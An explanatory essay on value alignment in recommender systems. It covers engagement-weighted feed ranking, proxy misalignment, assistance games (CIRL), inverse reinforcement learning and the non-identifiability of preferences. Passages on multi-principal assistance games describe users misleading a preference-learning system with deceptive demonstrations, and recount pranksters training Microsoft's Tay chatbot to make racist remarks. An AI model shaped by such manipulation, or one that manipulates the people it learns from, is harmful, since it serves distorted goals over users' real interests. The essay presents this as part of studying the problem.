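# Value alignment in recommender systems and how to identify what platforms optimise against users' interests

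## How feeds are ranked and what alignment asks of them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommender systems produce the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage, TikTok's For You page and the rows of films on Netflix. Platforms use them because there is far more material than anyone has time to look through. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites a company figure that Instagram users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds by 2016, just before Instagram began ranking the feed.

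Most large recommenders order items mainly by how likely the user is to click, watch, like, share or reply. Those actions are imperfect evidence of what a person values, since people click on headlines that disappoint them and watch things they later wish they had skipped. Value alignment, a term from AI safety research, means getting an AI system to act on the values of the people it serves. For a recommender, this means asking what users want from a feed, since their clicks only partly show it. It also means asking what the platform's ranking actually maximises and where that works against users.

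### One post through the pipeline

A cyclist opens a social media app. That day's posts include a guide to adjusting bicycle brakes, written by an account she follows. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the stages such a post passes through, using company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives much the same sequence.

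Automated moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules, usually for all users at once. Candidate generation, also known as retrieval, then cuts a pool of millions or billions of items down to a number that a slower model can examine, about 500 in the account by Thorburn and colleagues. Speed matters more than accuracy at this stage. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed, and X (2026) describes two sources of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a similarity search over everyone else's posts. For the search, one neural network turns the user and her history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. The brake guide comes from the first source, since she follows its author.

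Next, a machine learning model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions if she sees a given candidate. In May 2026 X listed fifteen of these actions, including liking, replying, reposting, pausing on the post and following its author. Marking "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting were the four negative actions on the list. X also claims to have removed every hand-written feature from the system, so the user's past engagement determines what counts as relevant to her.

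The ranking stage combines these predictions into one number. Write P(a | u, i) for the predicted probability that user u takes action a on item i, and wₐ for the weight that the platform gives to that action. The score is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

Suppose the brake guide competes with a post that attacks a new bike lane. The weights and probabilities below are invented, and the probabilities are larger than real ones to keep the arithmetic legible. (Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.)

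| Action | Weight | Guide: probability | Guide: points | Attack: probability | Attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Share | 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.16 |
| "Not interested" | −50 | 0.002 | −0.10 | 0.006 | −0.30 |
| Score | | | 0.25 | | 0.29 |

The attack ranks first, although the cyclist is three times as likely to like the guide and three times as likely to dismiss the attack. Its whole lead comes from replies. With a reply weight of 5, the guide would score 0.225 and the attack 0.09. The attack moves ahead once the reply weight exceeds about 8.9, even though nothing about the cyclist has changed.

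The ranking therefore depends heavily on who sets the weights and how. Thorburn and colleagues found that some platforms adjust weights by hand as priorities change, some personalise them, and some let an algorithm choose whatever weights best raise an overriding measure such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Outsiders seldom see the weights. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter had to post the weights separately because they were not in the code it released.

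X went further in August 2026. *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari) reported that the new release includes the parameters that weigh different signals, though X still withholds the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying a post's link 40 times the weight of a like. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade press report, repeats the 40-to-1 ratio and dates the working weights to 13 August.

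Such ratios are easy to misread because the weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of past likes or reports. The same blog post addresses the claim that one report on X cancels 468 likes, a figure people reached by dividing the penalty for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a report lowers a post's score by about 0.023 points, roughly what a 5% chance of a like adds.

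After calculating the sum, the recommender makes final adjustments. Many are forms of reranking, which means reordering items that the recommender has already selected. Without this step, one prolific author or one angry news story could fill the screen. On X, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. In the invented example, if the attack came from an account the user does not follow, its score would fall from 0.29 to about 0.22, and the guide would then appear above it.

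Whatever the cyclist does next becomes training data. Platforms fit their prediction models to past engagement, so the models learn from responses to what the system chose earlier. There is no record of whether she would have liked a post she never saw. A click on the top post may reflect interest, or only people's habit of looking at the top of a list first, and engineers have to separate the two. This feedback loop is one reason Narayanan doubts that outsiders can learn from published code what a feed does to people. The trained models, which platforms generally withhold for privacy reasons, and the interaction between users and ranking matter more than the code.

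### What engagement stands for

Engagement means observable actions on an item, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and watch time. User value means how good an item or a feed is for the user by the user's own standards, and nobody can observe it directly. Recommender systems therefore use engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that they optimise in place of user value.

Platforms have a practical reason for the substitution. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users or perhaps even a healthier public debate, but an algorithm can't use those goals directly to choose which post to show one person at a given moment. It can use engagement, because each user either responds to a post or doesn't. The same Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 trained their model on completed watches rather than thumbs-up ratings and surveys, because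 they had orders of magnitude more data on watching.

The YouTube choice was between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do, such as watching a video, and stated preferences, which people report when asked, such as in a survey. Stated preferences are scarce, and people do not always know or admit what they like. Revealed preferences are abundant, but they depend on what was on offer and how much thought went into the choice. How well they track user value also varies by setting. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, observe that many of the problems are milder in search engines and online shops, where people express their intent more clearly, and that the most troubling side effects tend to come from endless scrolling and autoplay.

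Inverse reinforcement learning is a more careful way to reason from behaviour. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that maximises a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function, or goals, that would explain observed behaviour. An engagement model only has to predict whether the cyclist will keep watching clips at two in the morning. To infer her goals, an observer must also assume something about how she chooses. If people reliably do what is best for them, the late clips must be worth more to her than sleep. If people sometimes fail to stop, she may keep watching even though she wants to be asleep. The method also applies to companies, since an observer can try to infer a platform's objective from its conduct.

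### Whose values

Stray and colleagues start from the general value alignment problem, which is to make an AI system's behaviour fit the values of its principal, the party it acts for. A feed has at least two principals, the user and the platform. Stray and colleagues define the recommender alignment problem as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, the system's designers and society as a whole. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adds content producers and people who never use the product to this list.

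These claims conflict in some cases, and the definition doesn't specify what to do then. The 2022 paper gives the example of a user who seems to have an eating disorder and asks for dieting videos. If research indicates that such videos harm people with eating disorders, is the system allowed to refuse her request, or is it required to? Narayanan points to people who love the election misinformation they read; a feed could suit each of them perfectly and still do damage.

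It still makes sense to begin with the user, because engagement is supposed to be evidence about the user, and researchers can check how good that evidence is by asking people or changing their feeds. Effects on society are much harder to test. Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. The comparison assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. If a ranking change degrades public debate, it does so for both groups, so comparing them may not reveal the harm. Narayanan considers this kind of harm impossible to measure by experiments on users, even in theory. Concentrating on the user is therefore limited, because a feed could pass every test of user value and still be bad for society.

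### Three faults under one name

Misalignment means a systematic difference between what the system optimises and user value. People use the word for faults with quite different remedies.

One problem is a poor proxy used in good faith. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. In 2018, Facebook introduced a score named "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family, and gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. It cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight on comments high, and Narayanan suspects, but cannot confirm, that this again rewarded divisive posts. A bad proxy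 can also hurt the company. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. If the proxy is the only problem, a better measure should help both users and the company.

A better measure does not help much when the platform's commercial interest conflicts with the user's. In early 2021 Facebook trained models on user surveys to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version to keep usage up. This is imperfect evidence of a conflict, because the survey asked about the world rather than the respondent's own feed, and people who opened the app less may have missed something they valued. The two interests can also align. Platforms track whether people return the next day, which gives them a reason to avoid feeds that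 leave users feeling bad after a couple of hours.

A user's own preferences can also conflict. Stray and colleagues note that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect, and Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who enjoys an angry video in the moment and regrets it later. Even if a well-meaning company could measure perfectly what she wants now, somebody would still have to decide whether her preference in the moment or her later judgment should count for more. Autoplay can combine all of these problems, since it raises watch time, helps sell advertising and keeps people watching when they are too tired to stop.

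### How alignment researchers took up the problem

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made an early case for treating recommenders as an alignment problem in a 2019 essay for the effective altruism community, which tries to direct effort to where it does the most good. They wrote that the most popular systems optimise metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about", and they wanted recommenders to serve what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. Their main argument, though, was that work on recommenders could help researchers align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Because recommenders already serve billions of people, researchers could use them to test ways of learning human preferences and quickly find out what fails.

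They also estimated the harm. Facebook, YouTube and Netflix together took up about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years per year. If misaligned ranking makes that time 1% worse, the annual loss is a million years of healthy life. The hours come from company figures, but the 1% is a guess, and Vendrov expressed very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. They gave no measurement for the weak correlation either. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". They saw risks in their own proposal too. Success with feeds could create false confidence in more powerful systems, and a tool that can reduce anger could also be used to increase it.

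Both men co-wrote the paper that defined the recommender alignment problem. Their employer had their names withheld from earlier versions of the paper, one of which appeared at a machine learning workshop in 2020. Nathan Lambert, a reinforcement learning researcher, responded to the workshop version in Interconnects' *Recommendations are a game*. He described recommendation as a slow form of batch reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a new policy from a large log of past actions and rewards. Companies log what people do, work out what to show next, release an update and log again, with engineers making the updates that a learning algorithm would make in the textbook version. The user is a player in this game, but the loop uses only clicks and other proxies for her reward, never the reward itself. Lambert's preferred remedy was a machine that never treats its model of what people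 want as complete, and that acts more cautiously the less certain it is. The assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the person's reward but only the person knows what it is, expresses that idea mathematically.

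## The recommender as an assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the assistance game under the name CIRL. In this game, a robot's fixed objective is to maximise a person's reward, and it treats her behaviour as evidence about what that reward is. This easily fixes a problem with using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's reward function and then having the robot maximise that function as its own. Taken literally, that approach produces a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning and learns to seek coffee for itself.

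Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as if nobody were learning from her. But someone who knows that a machine is learning from her will point things out, exaggerate, or do a job slowly so that each step is visible. Engagement models make the same assumption when they treat a click as though the user had no idea that it would change what she sees in her feed tomorrow.

### The 2016 model

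A CIRL game has two players, a person and a machine, and these components:

- S, the set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴹ, the actions open to the person and to the machine.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, with a reward function r(s, aᴴ, aᴹ; θ). The parameter θ stands for what this particular person wants.
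- P₀, the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Chance draws a starting state and a θ from the prior. The person sees θ and the machine does not. At each step both see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did and score the same reward. The best pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, maximises

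E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴹ; θ) ]

Teaching and learning happen in the best solution because they raise the reward that the players share, with no separate bonus for either. The machine's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the machine can infer how well it is doing only from the person's behaviour.

Cooperative games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. General algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. CIRL games are easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. The coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule that specifies an action for each possible θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in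 which a single decision-maker can't see the full state and keeps a probability distribution over what it might be. The number of hidden states is |S| · |Θ|, the number of world states times the number of possible reward parameters.

Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, meaning its probability distribution over θ. In a feed, years of click history would matter only through their effect on the machine's belief about what the user values. POMDPs are still difficult to solve, and the coordinator is fictional. The calculation assumes that the person and the machine both follow a plan agreed in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

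### Why expert behaviour teaches badly

A small example in the paper shows what a person loses by acting as if no one were learning from her. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, since one of each is worth only 1. A machine that expects her to act this way takes two staples as a sign that she prefers staples, possibly by a lot, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

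Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and the mixed route is always worth 51, so the two are equal at θ = 41/92. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone maximising her immediate reward, rather than teaching, would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a teacher steered a robot around a grid and the robot inferred from the path which areas were valuable. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, a teacher who chose an informative path outperformed an expert who simply maximised reward. In the case they illustrate, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The robot did best when it assumed the teacher was moderately error-prone, because many reward functions predict the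 same path for a perfect teacher, and a path assumed to be random carries no information about reward. The teachers were programs, so the experiment shows that informative teaching can help, but not that people teach this way. Still, a user who only opens her favourite kind of post similarly gives a recommender little information about what else she values.

### A feed in the same terms

| In the game | In a feed | Where the fit is loose |
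|---|---|---|
| State | Available posts, the user's history, what is on her screen | The recommender can't observe her mood or her life outside the app, and she can't see the candidate posts |
| Person's actions | Clicking, scrolling past, replying, tapping "not interested", leaving | The platform designs the buttons, and many carry little information about value |
| Machine's actions | Choosing and ordering posts, asking a question | Survey answers are scarce beside clicks |
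| Transitions | New posts arrive; the user reacts and returns, or doesn't | Authors and other users also affect what happens next |
| θ | What this user values | She may not know it, and the feed may change it |
| Reward | User value | The company earns its money from something else |
| Prior | The mix of tastes among users | The platform can estimate it from its logs; the user has no access to it |
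| Discount factor | How much next month's value counts against tonight's | User and company may have different horizons, while the game has only one |

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects to the assumption that the person sees θ, because someone who could observe her own reward function could simply specify it to an ordinary reinforcement learning system. On this view, the hard part is finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they want, and the model assumes much of that difficulty away. The objection applies strongly to feeds, since few people could write down what they want from one. A weaker and more plausible assumption is that a user can often tell whether an evening's feed was worth her time, even if she can't describe the rule behind her judgment. The machine can still update its belief about θ by treating her reported judgments as noisy evidence.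 The results about teaching hold up less well, because a user who doesn't know θ can't deliberately teach it.

### Essays and quarrels

In an invented example, a feed has one slot, which holds either an essay or a quarrel. Half the users are type 1 and half are type 2, and the recommender can't tell them apart. Values are per post shown, whether or not the user clicks.

| | Essay: value | Essay: click rate | Quarrel: value | Quarrel: click rate |
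|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.6 |

Quarrels draw 0.55 clicks per showing on average and essays 0.15, so a recommender that ranks by clicks shows quarrels to everyone. Mean user value is then 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. A recommender that maximises expected user value, with no more information about individual users, shows essays to everyone and achieves a mean of 1.5. However, type-2 users, who got 2 from the click-ranked feed, now get 0.

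To do better the machine has to learn who is who, and clicks are slow teachers. Let p be the probability that a user is type 2. It starts at 0.50. If she clicks on a quarrel, Bayes' rule gives

p = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

Essays remain the better choice until p exceeds 2/3, so the machine should still show essays after the click. It should switch to quarrels only after four quarrel clicks in a row. A machine that shows only essays would switch to quarrels only after a user ignored six essays in a row, and 26% of type-1 users would also ignore their first six.

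Asking users what they want works much better. Suppose the machine asks each user one question about which kind of post she wants, and users answer correctly 90% of the time. Then 45% of users are type 1 and get essays, 45% are type 2 and get quarrels, and the remaining 10% get the wrong kind of post. Mean value rises to 0.45 × 3 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × (−1) + 0.05 × 0 = 2.2, compared with 2.5 under perfect knowledge. Following answers that are correct with probability q yields 3q − 0.5, which beats showing everyone essays only if q is above 2/3. A question so confusing that accuracy falls to 2/3 or below is therefore worth nothing here, however many people answer it. At 90% accuracy, the question adds 0.7 to the mean value of every later post, which soon outweighs the brief annoyance of being asked.

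Users could also teach the machine through their clicks. Type-1 users might notice that clicking on quarrels brings more quarrels, and stop clicking on them. If the machine accounts for this, it can learn from showing each user one quarrel. A click proves that the user is type 2, while no click lowers p to 0.29. Later posts are then worth 2.1 on average, nearly as much as with the question. If the machine still assumes the old click rates, p moves to 0.55 or 0.44, depending on whether the user clicks. Everyone then gets essays, and mean value stays at 1.5 despite the type-1 users' restraint.

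In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) defines a pedagogic equilibrium as a matching pair of strategies, one for the person teaching and one for the machine learning. A game can have several such equilibria, and mismatched strategies can leave both person and machine worse off than if neither had tried to communicate. He finds this risk greatest when the person's actions only send a signal, as in his assistive bandit, a game where a machine helps someone who is still finding out what she likes. When actions also bring their own rewards, they give the machine firmer evidence of what the person wants.

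### A platform with its own payoff

So far the machine's objective has been user value, because CIRL defines it that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their model with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer has to design incentives for an employee with her own desires. In AI, they argue, misalignment comes entirely from the machine's lack of information about the right reward, which designers could program in if they could write it down.

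That may hold for ranking software, but not for the company that chooses what the software maximises. In a footnote to his thesis, Hadfield-Menell treats engagement ranking as a system that optimises a narrow objective too well, but concedes that a correct definition of "good" engagement would still leave the regulatory problem of getting companies to adopt it.

Suppose the platform in the essay example optimises only for clicks. Type-1 users click on quarrels more than on essays (0.5 against 0.2), and so do type-2 users (0.6 against 0.1), so the platform would show quarrels to both even if it knew every user's type. Asking the question adds 0.7 per post for users but no clicks, so the platform has no reason to ask it. The machine in an assistance game is cautious and curious because it is uncertain about θ, and that uncertainty only matters if its objective contains θ.

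Most companies probably fall between these extremes. We can model such a company as maximising user value plus w times clicks, where w is what a click is worth to it in units of user value. If it can't tell the types apart, it shows quarrels to everyone once w exceeds 2.5, but if it can, it shows them to type-1 users only once w exceeds about 13.3. A company with w = 5 would therefore serve type-1 users badly until it could identify them, and then serve them well without any change in its motives. At w = 20, better knowledge of users wouldn't help type-1 users. Outsiders would have to infer w from how the platform behaves.

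Other game-theoretic work on recommenders does not assume that the platform and user share a reward. *Collaborative Competitive filtering II* (2012) models recommendation as a set of non-cooperative games, one per user, in which the recommender is a monopoly seller and the user is a buyer. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) defines an "engagement learner" as a platform whose payoff is the sum of the ratings it records, where ratings stand in for views, likes and watch time. If a group of users agrees to give high ratings to items they would otherwise have rated zero, the platform's payoff rises even though nobody's true preferences have changed. These definitions describe an advertising-funded business better than CIRL does, but they do not explain how such a business would come to serve its users. CIRL is more useful as a benchmark, since it describes what a recommender would do if user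 value were its objective.

### More than one principal

An assistance game can include competing interests by having one machine help several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) defines a game in which the machine acts for N people, each with a private reward function, and gives recommendation systems as an example. The machine maximises some measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of everyone's rewards or the reward of the worst-off person. But each person wants only her own reward, so she may do better by misleading the machine, which could never happen in CIRL.

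To find out whether a designer can remove the temptation, Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. They call a mechanism straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. When people care little about their demonstrations compared with what the machine does afterwards, a deterministic straightforward mechanism must either restrict the machine to two possible outcomes or let a single person choose. Randomising doesn't help much, because the straightforward mechanisms are then lotteries over equally unattractive rules. The problem doesn't arise in the essay example, where the slot has only two possible contents, but it does arise when ranking thousands of posts.

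To see what manipulation looks like, they pooled demonstrations from two simulated people on a small grid and ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The second person cared about two features. When the first person cared about one of the same features, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first cared only about a third feature, the second did better by demonstrating a path she would never have taken on her own. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can find such misleading demonstrations quickly, so designers can't rely on computational difficulty to prevent manipulation.

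Even when people choose honestly, their choices may not tell the machine enough to find the best option overall. The follow-up gives an example with three options, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would pick it, so a machine that observes only their favourites cannot discover this compromise.

The follow-up also offers a way around the impossibility result. Demonstrations often have direct consequences for the people who make them, which gives those people a reason to be honest. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and people weight the direct results of a demonstration more than M times as heavily as the machine's later action, each person does best by being honest. For a single choice, this is because a misleading demonstration gives up at least one unit of direct reward, which is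 weighted at more than M, while swaying the machine can gain at most M. Weaker consequences reduce the incentive to mislead but don't remove it. In a vote with three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when the vote itself carries a reward equal in weight to the outcome. The earlier paper puts the reduction at only a ninth, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

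Sitting through a dull video to influence a feed's algorithm takes time, while a tap or a survey answer takes almost none. The answers that helped most in the essay example are therefore also the easiest to fake. Users have little motive to fake answers that affect only their own feeds, but they do have one when many people's signals are combined into a shared ranking, such as a list of trending posts.

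The theorem is less useful for understanding the conflict between users and the platform, because it concerns principals whose preferences a neutral machine has to discover. The company writes the objective, so it doesn't need to demonstrate its preferences. In Gibbard's terms, a platform that ranks purely for its own payoff is closest to the case where one party chooses. Fickinger and colleagues distinguish conflict among users from conflict between users and creators in their discussion of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters trained to make racist remarks within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016. Tay's creators wanted it to talk like a normal person, while its users wanted entertainment, and some wanted much more offensive entertainment than others. The paper deals mainly with manipulation and exaggeration by users and does not address the conflict between users and creators.

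### Learning to play

CIRL describes the best pair of policies without showing how a person and a machine could learn them by interacting. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a July 2026 paper, give what they describe as the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated play. In each of T rounds the person sees her current preference and acts. The machine sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The measure of success is assistance regret:

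regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward achieved)

The guarantees hold for α = 1 − 1/e, so as T grows, the average reward per round approaches at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. Total regret against this benchmark grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the machine, regret grows no faster than about √T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on √T.

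Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the optimum. To see why, suppose a feed gives a user k buttons to press, and the recommender has to attach one response to each. Every response suits some tastes and not others. Choosing k responses that cover as many tastes as possible is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 63% of the optimum is known to be intractable. A guarantee of 63% is attainable because each new response adds less coverage than it would have added to a smaller set, and good approximation methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

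Learning separately adds a coordination problem for the person and the machine. The paper solves it by having the person follow a plan that rarely changes while the machine adapts quickly. The machine runs a separate learning process for each action the person might take.

None of this transfers directly to a feed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume the machine sees the reward after each round, but a recommender never observes user value. Their guarantees also require the person to follow a prescribed algorithm, which users won't do, and the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds, then in some games every algorithm falls behind at a constant rate. With ten possible preferences and nine signals, the loss is at least 0.4 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. Users aren't adversaries, so this worst case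 is too pessimistic for a feed, but the guarantees don't cover a recommender that changes what its users want.

Experiments have meanwhile moved to larger problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build structures in the video game Minecraft. The builder knows the target structure, and the assistant has to infer it from about 10^400 possibilities. Most earlier studies allowed only a handful of reward functions. The assistant completed about 27% of the target on structures it had not met in training, and outperformed one trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In that comparison the builder was a model trained to imitate people. The result is evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. In Minecraft, however, the experimenters know the target and can measure exactly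 how much of it the assistant has built, which the designers of a feed cannot do for what its users want.

Searches of the research literature found no recommender, deployed or experimental, built as an assistance game, though a company could run one without announcing it. Hadfield-Menell's thesis lists value-aligned content recommendation under future work. In the essay example, the click rates for each type of user are given. A real platform would face the large obstacle of estimating how clicks depend on what people value without seeing what they value.

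## Inferring what users want from what they do

Inferring what people value from their clicks requires a model of how people choose. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict people's choices from their preferences, from inverse models, which infer preferences from choices. Every inverse model contains a forward model, so anyone who ranks by clicks hoping to serve users assumes that people click on what is good for them.

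### Noisy rationality

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning often assume noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. A noisily rational person might choose any option, but she chooses better ones more often:

P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · v(b))

Here v(a) is the value of option a to her, and the sum runs over all her options. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. With two options, an observer can turn the formula round and calculate the difference in value from how often she chooses each:

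v(a) − v(b) = (1/β) · ln(P(a) / P(b))

If the cyclist who watches clips at two in the morning lets the next clip play 80% of the time, an observer who sets β at 1 will conclude that another clip is worth 1.39 units more to her than stopping. If β is really 0.5, the right figure is 2.77. An error in β therefore distorts how much she seems to want the clip, which matters if the recommender has to weigh the clip against something else. But no positive value of β makes stopping the better option, because mistakes in this model are random, so whatever a person does most often must be what she wants most.

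Now suppose autoplay makes her act as if another clip were worth 2 units more than it is, because stopping takes effort and continuing doesn't. With β at 1, the true difference in value is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so she would be better off stopping. This explanation fits the 80% as well as the first one but implies the opposite preference.

More data makes an observer with the wrong model more confident, but not more accurate. Without the autoplay effect, someone who preferred stopping by 0.61 would let the next clip play only 35% of the time. If the cyclist watches ten more clips in a row, an observer who ignores autoplay will find that the evidence favours "she wants the clips" over "she would rather stop" by more than 3,000 to 1. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites earlier work that found this weakness. Noisy rationality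 explains several sets of human data fairly well, but people also make systematic errors, which bias the inference.

### Telling goals from errors

Switching autoplay off can show whether it affects the cyclist's behaviour, but not whether it distorts her choices or gives her something she values. If she continues only 35% of the time without it, autoplay was clearly affecting her behaviour. But perhaps she likes not having to choose, and autoplay made the clips 2 units more enjoyable.

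Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that behaviour regardless. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

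Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- She has no goals at all and just behaves as she does.
- Her goal at each moment is to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
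- Her goal at each moment is to avoid doing what she does, and she always fails.

Each of these is little longer than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong her biases are and when they apply. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need many such details. Even if an observer had a realistic explanation, reversing both its goals and its planner would produce another explanation that fits equally well and is about as long.

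This second part of the argument is less certain than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are long is a conjecture supported by examples. The stakes are high if the conjecture is right, because an assistant that assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out a very bad outcome. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause.

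Absurd explanations, such as that users hate everything they do, pose little practical danger because nobody would design a feed around them. The difficulty for designers is choosing between plausible explanations, such as the two for autoplay. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree when judging one another's goals and mistakes.

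One possible assumption is that the cyclist's opinion the next morning counts for more than what she did at two o'clock. Asking her doesn't fully avoid the problem, because people's reports of their own values change even with the order of the questions, and people miss some of their own biases. But asking replaces an unstated assumption about clicks with one that users can see and dispute.

### Users who are still finding out what they like

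Noisy rationality also assumes that people already know their own tastes. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, dropped that assumption. A multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, whose average rewards she doesn't know. She has to balance trying unfamiliar arms against sticking with the best one so far. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

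1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards she received.
2. The machine sees her suggestion and pulls either that arm or another one.
3. The person sees which arm the machine pulled and receives the reward, which the machine never sees.

The pair's regret is the total reward they lose compared with pulling the best arm every time.

Helping someone who knows her own tastes is easy. If she suggests the best arm more often than any other, the machine can pull the arm she has suggested most often. Its mistakes soon stop, so its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. But in some games, the regret of a player who has to learn from rewards grows at least logarithmically with time, even with the best possible strategy.

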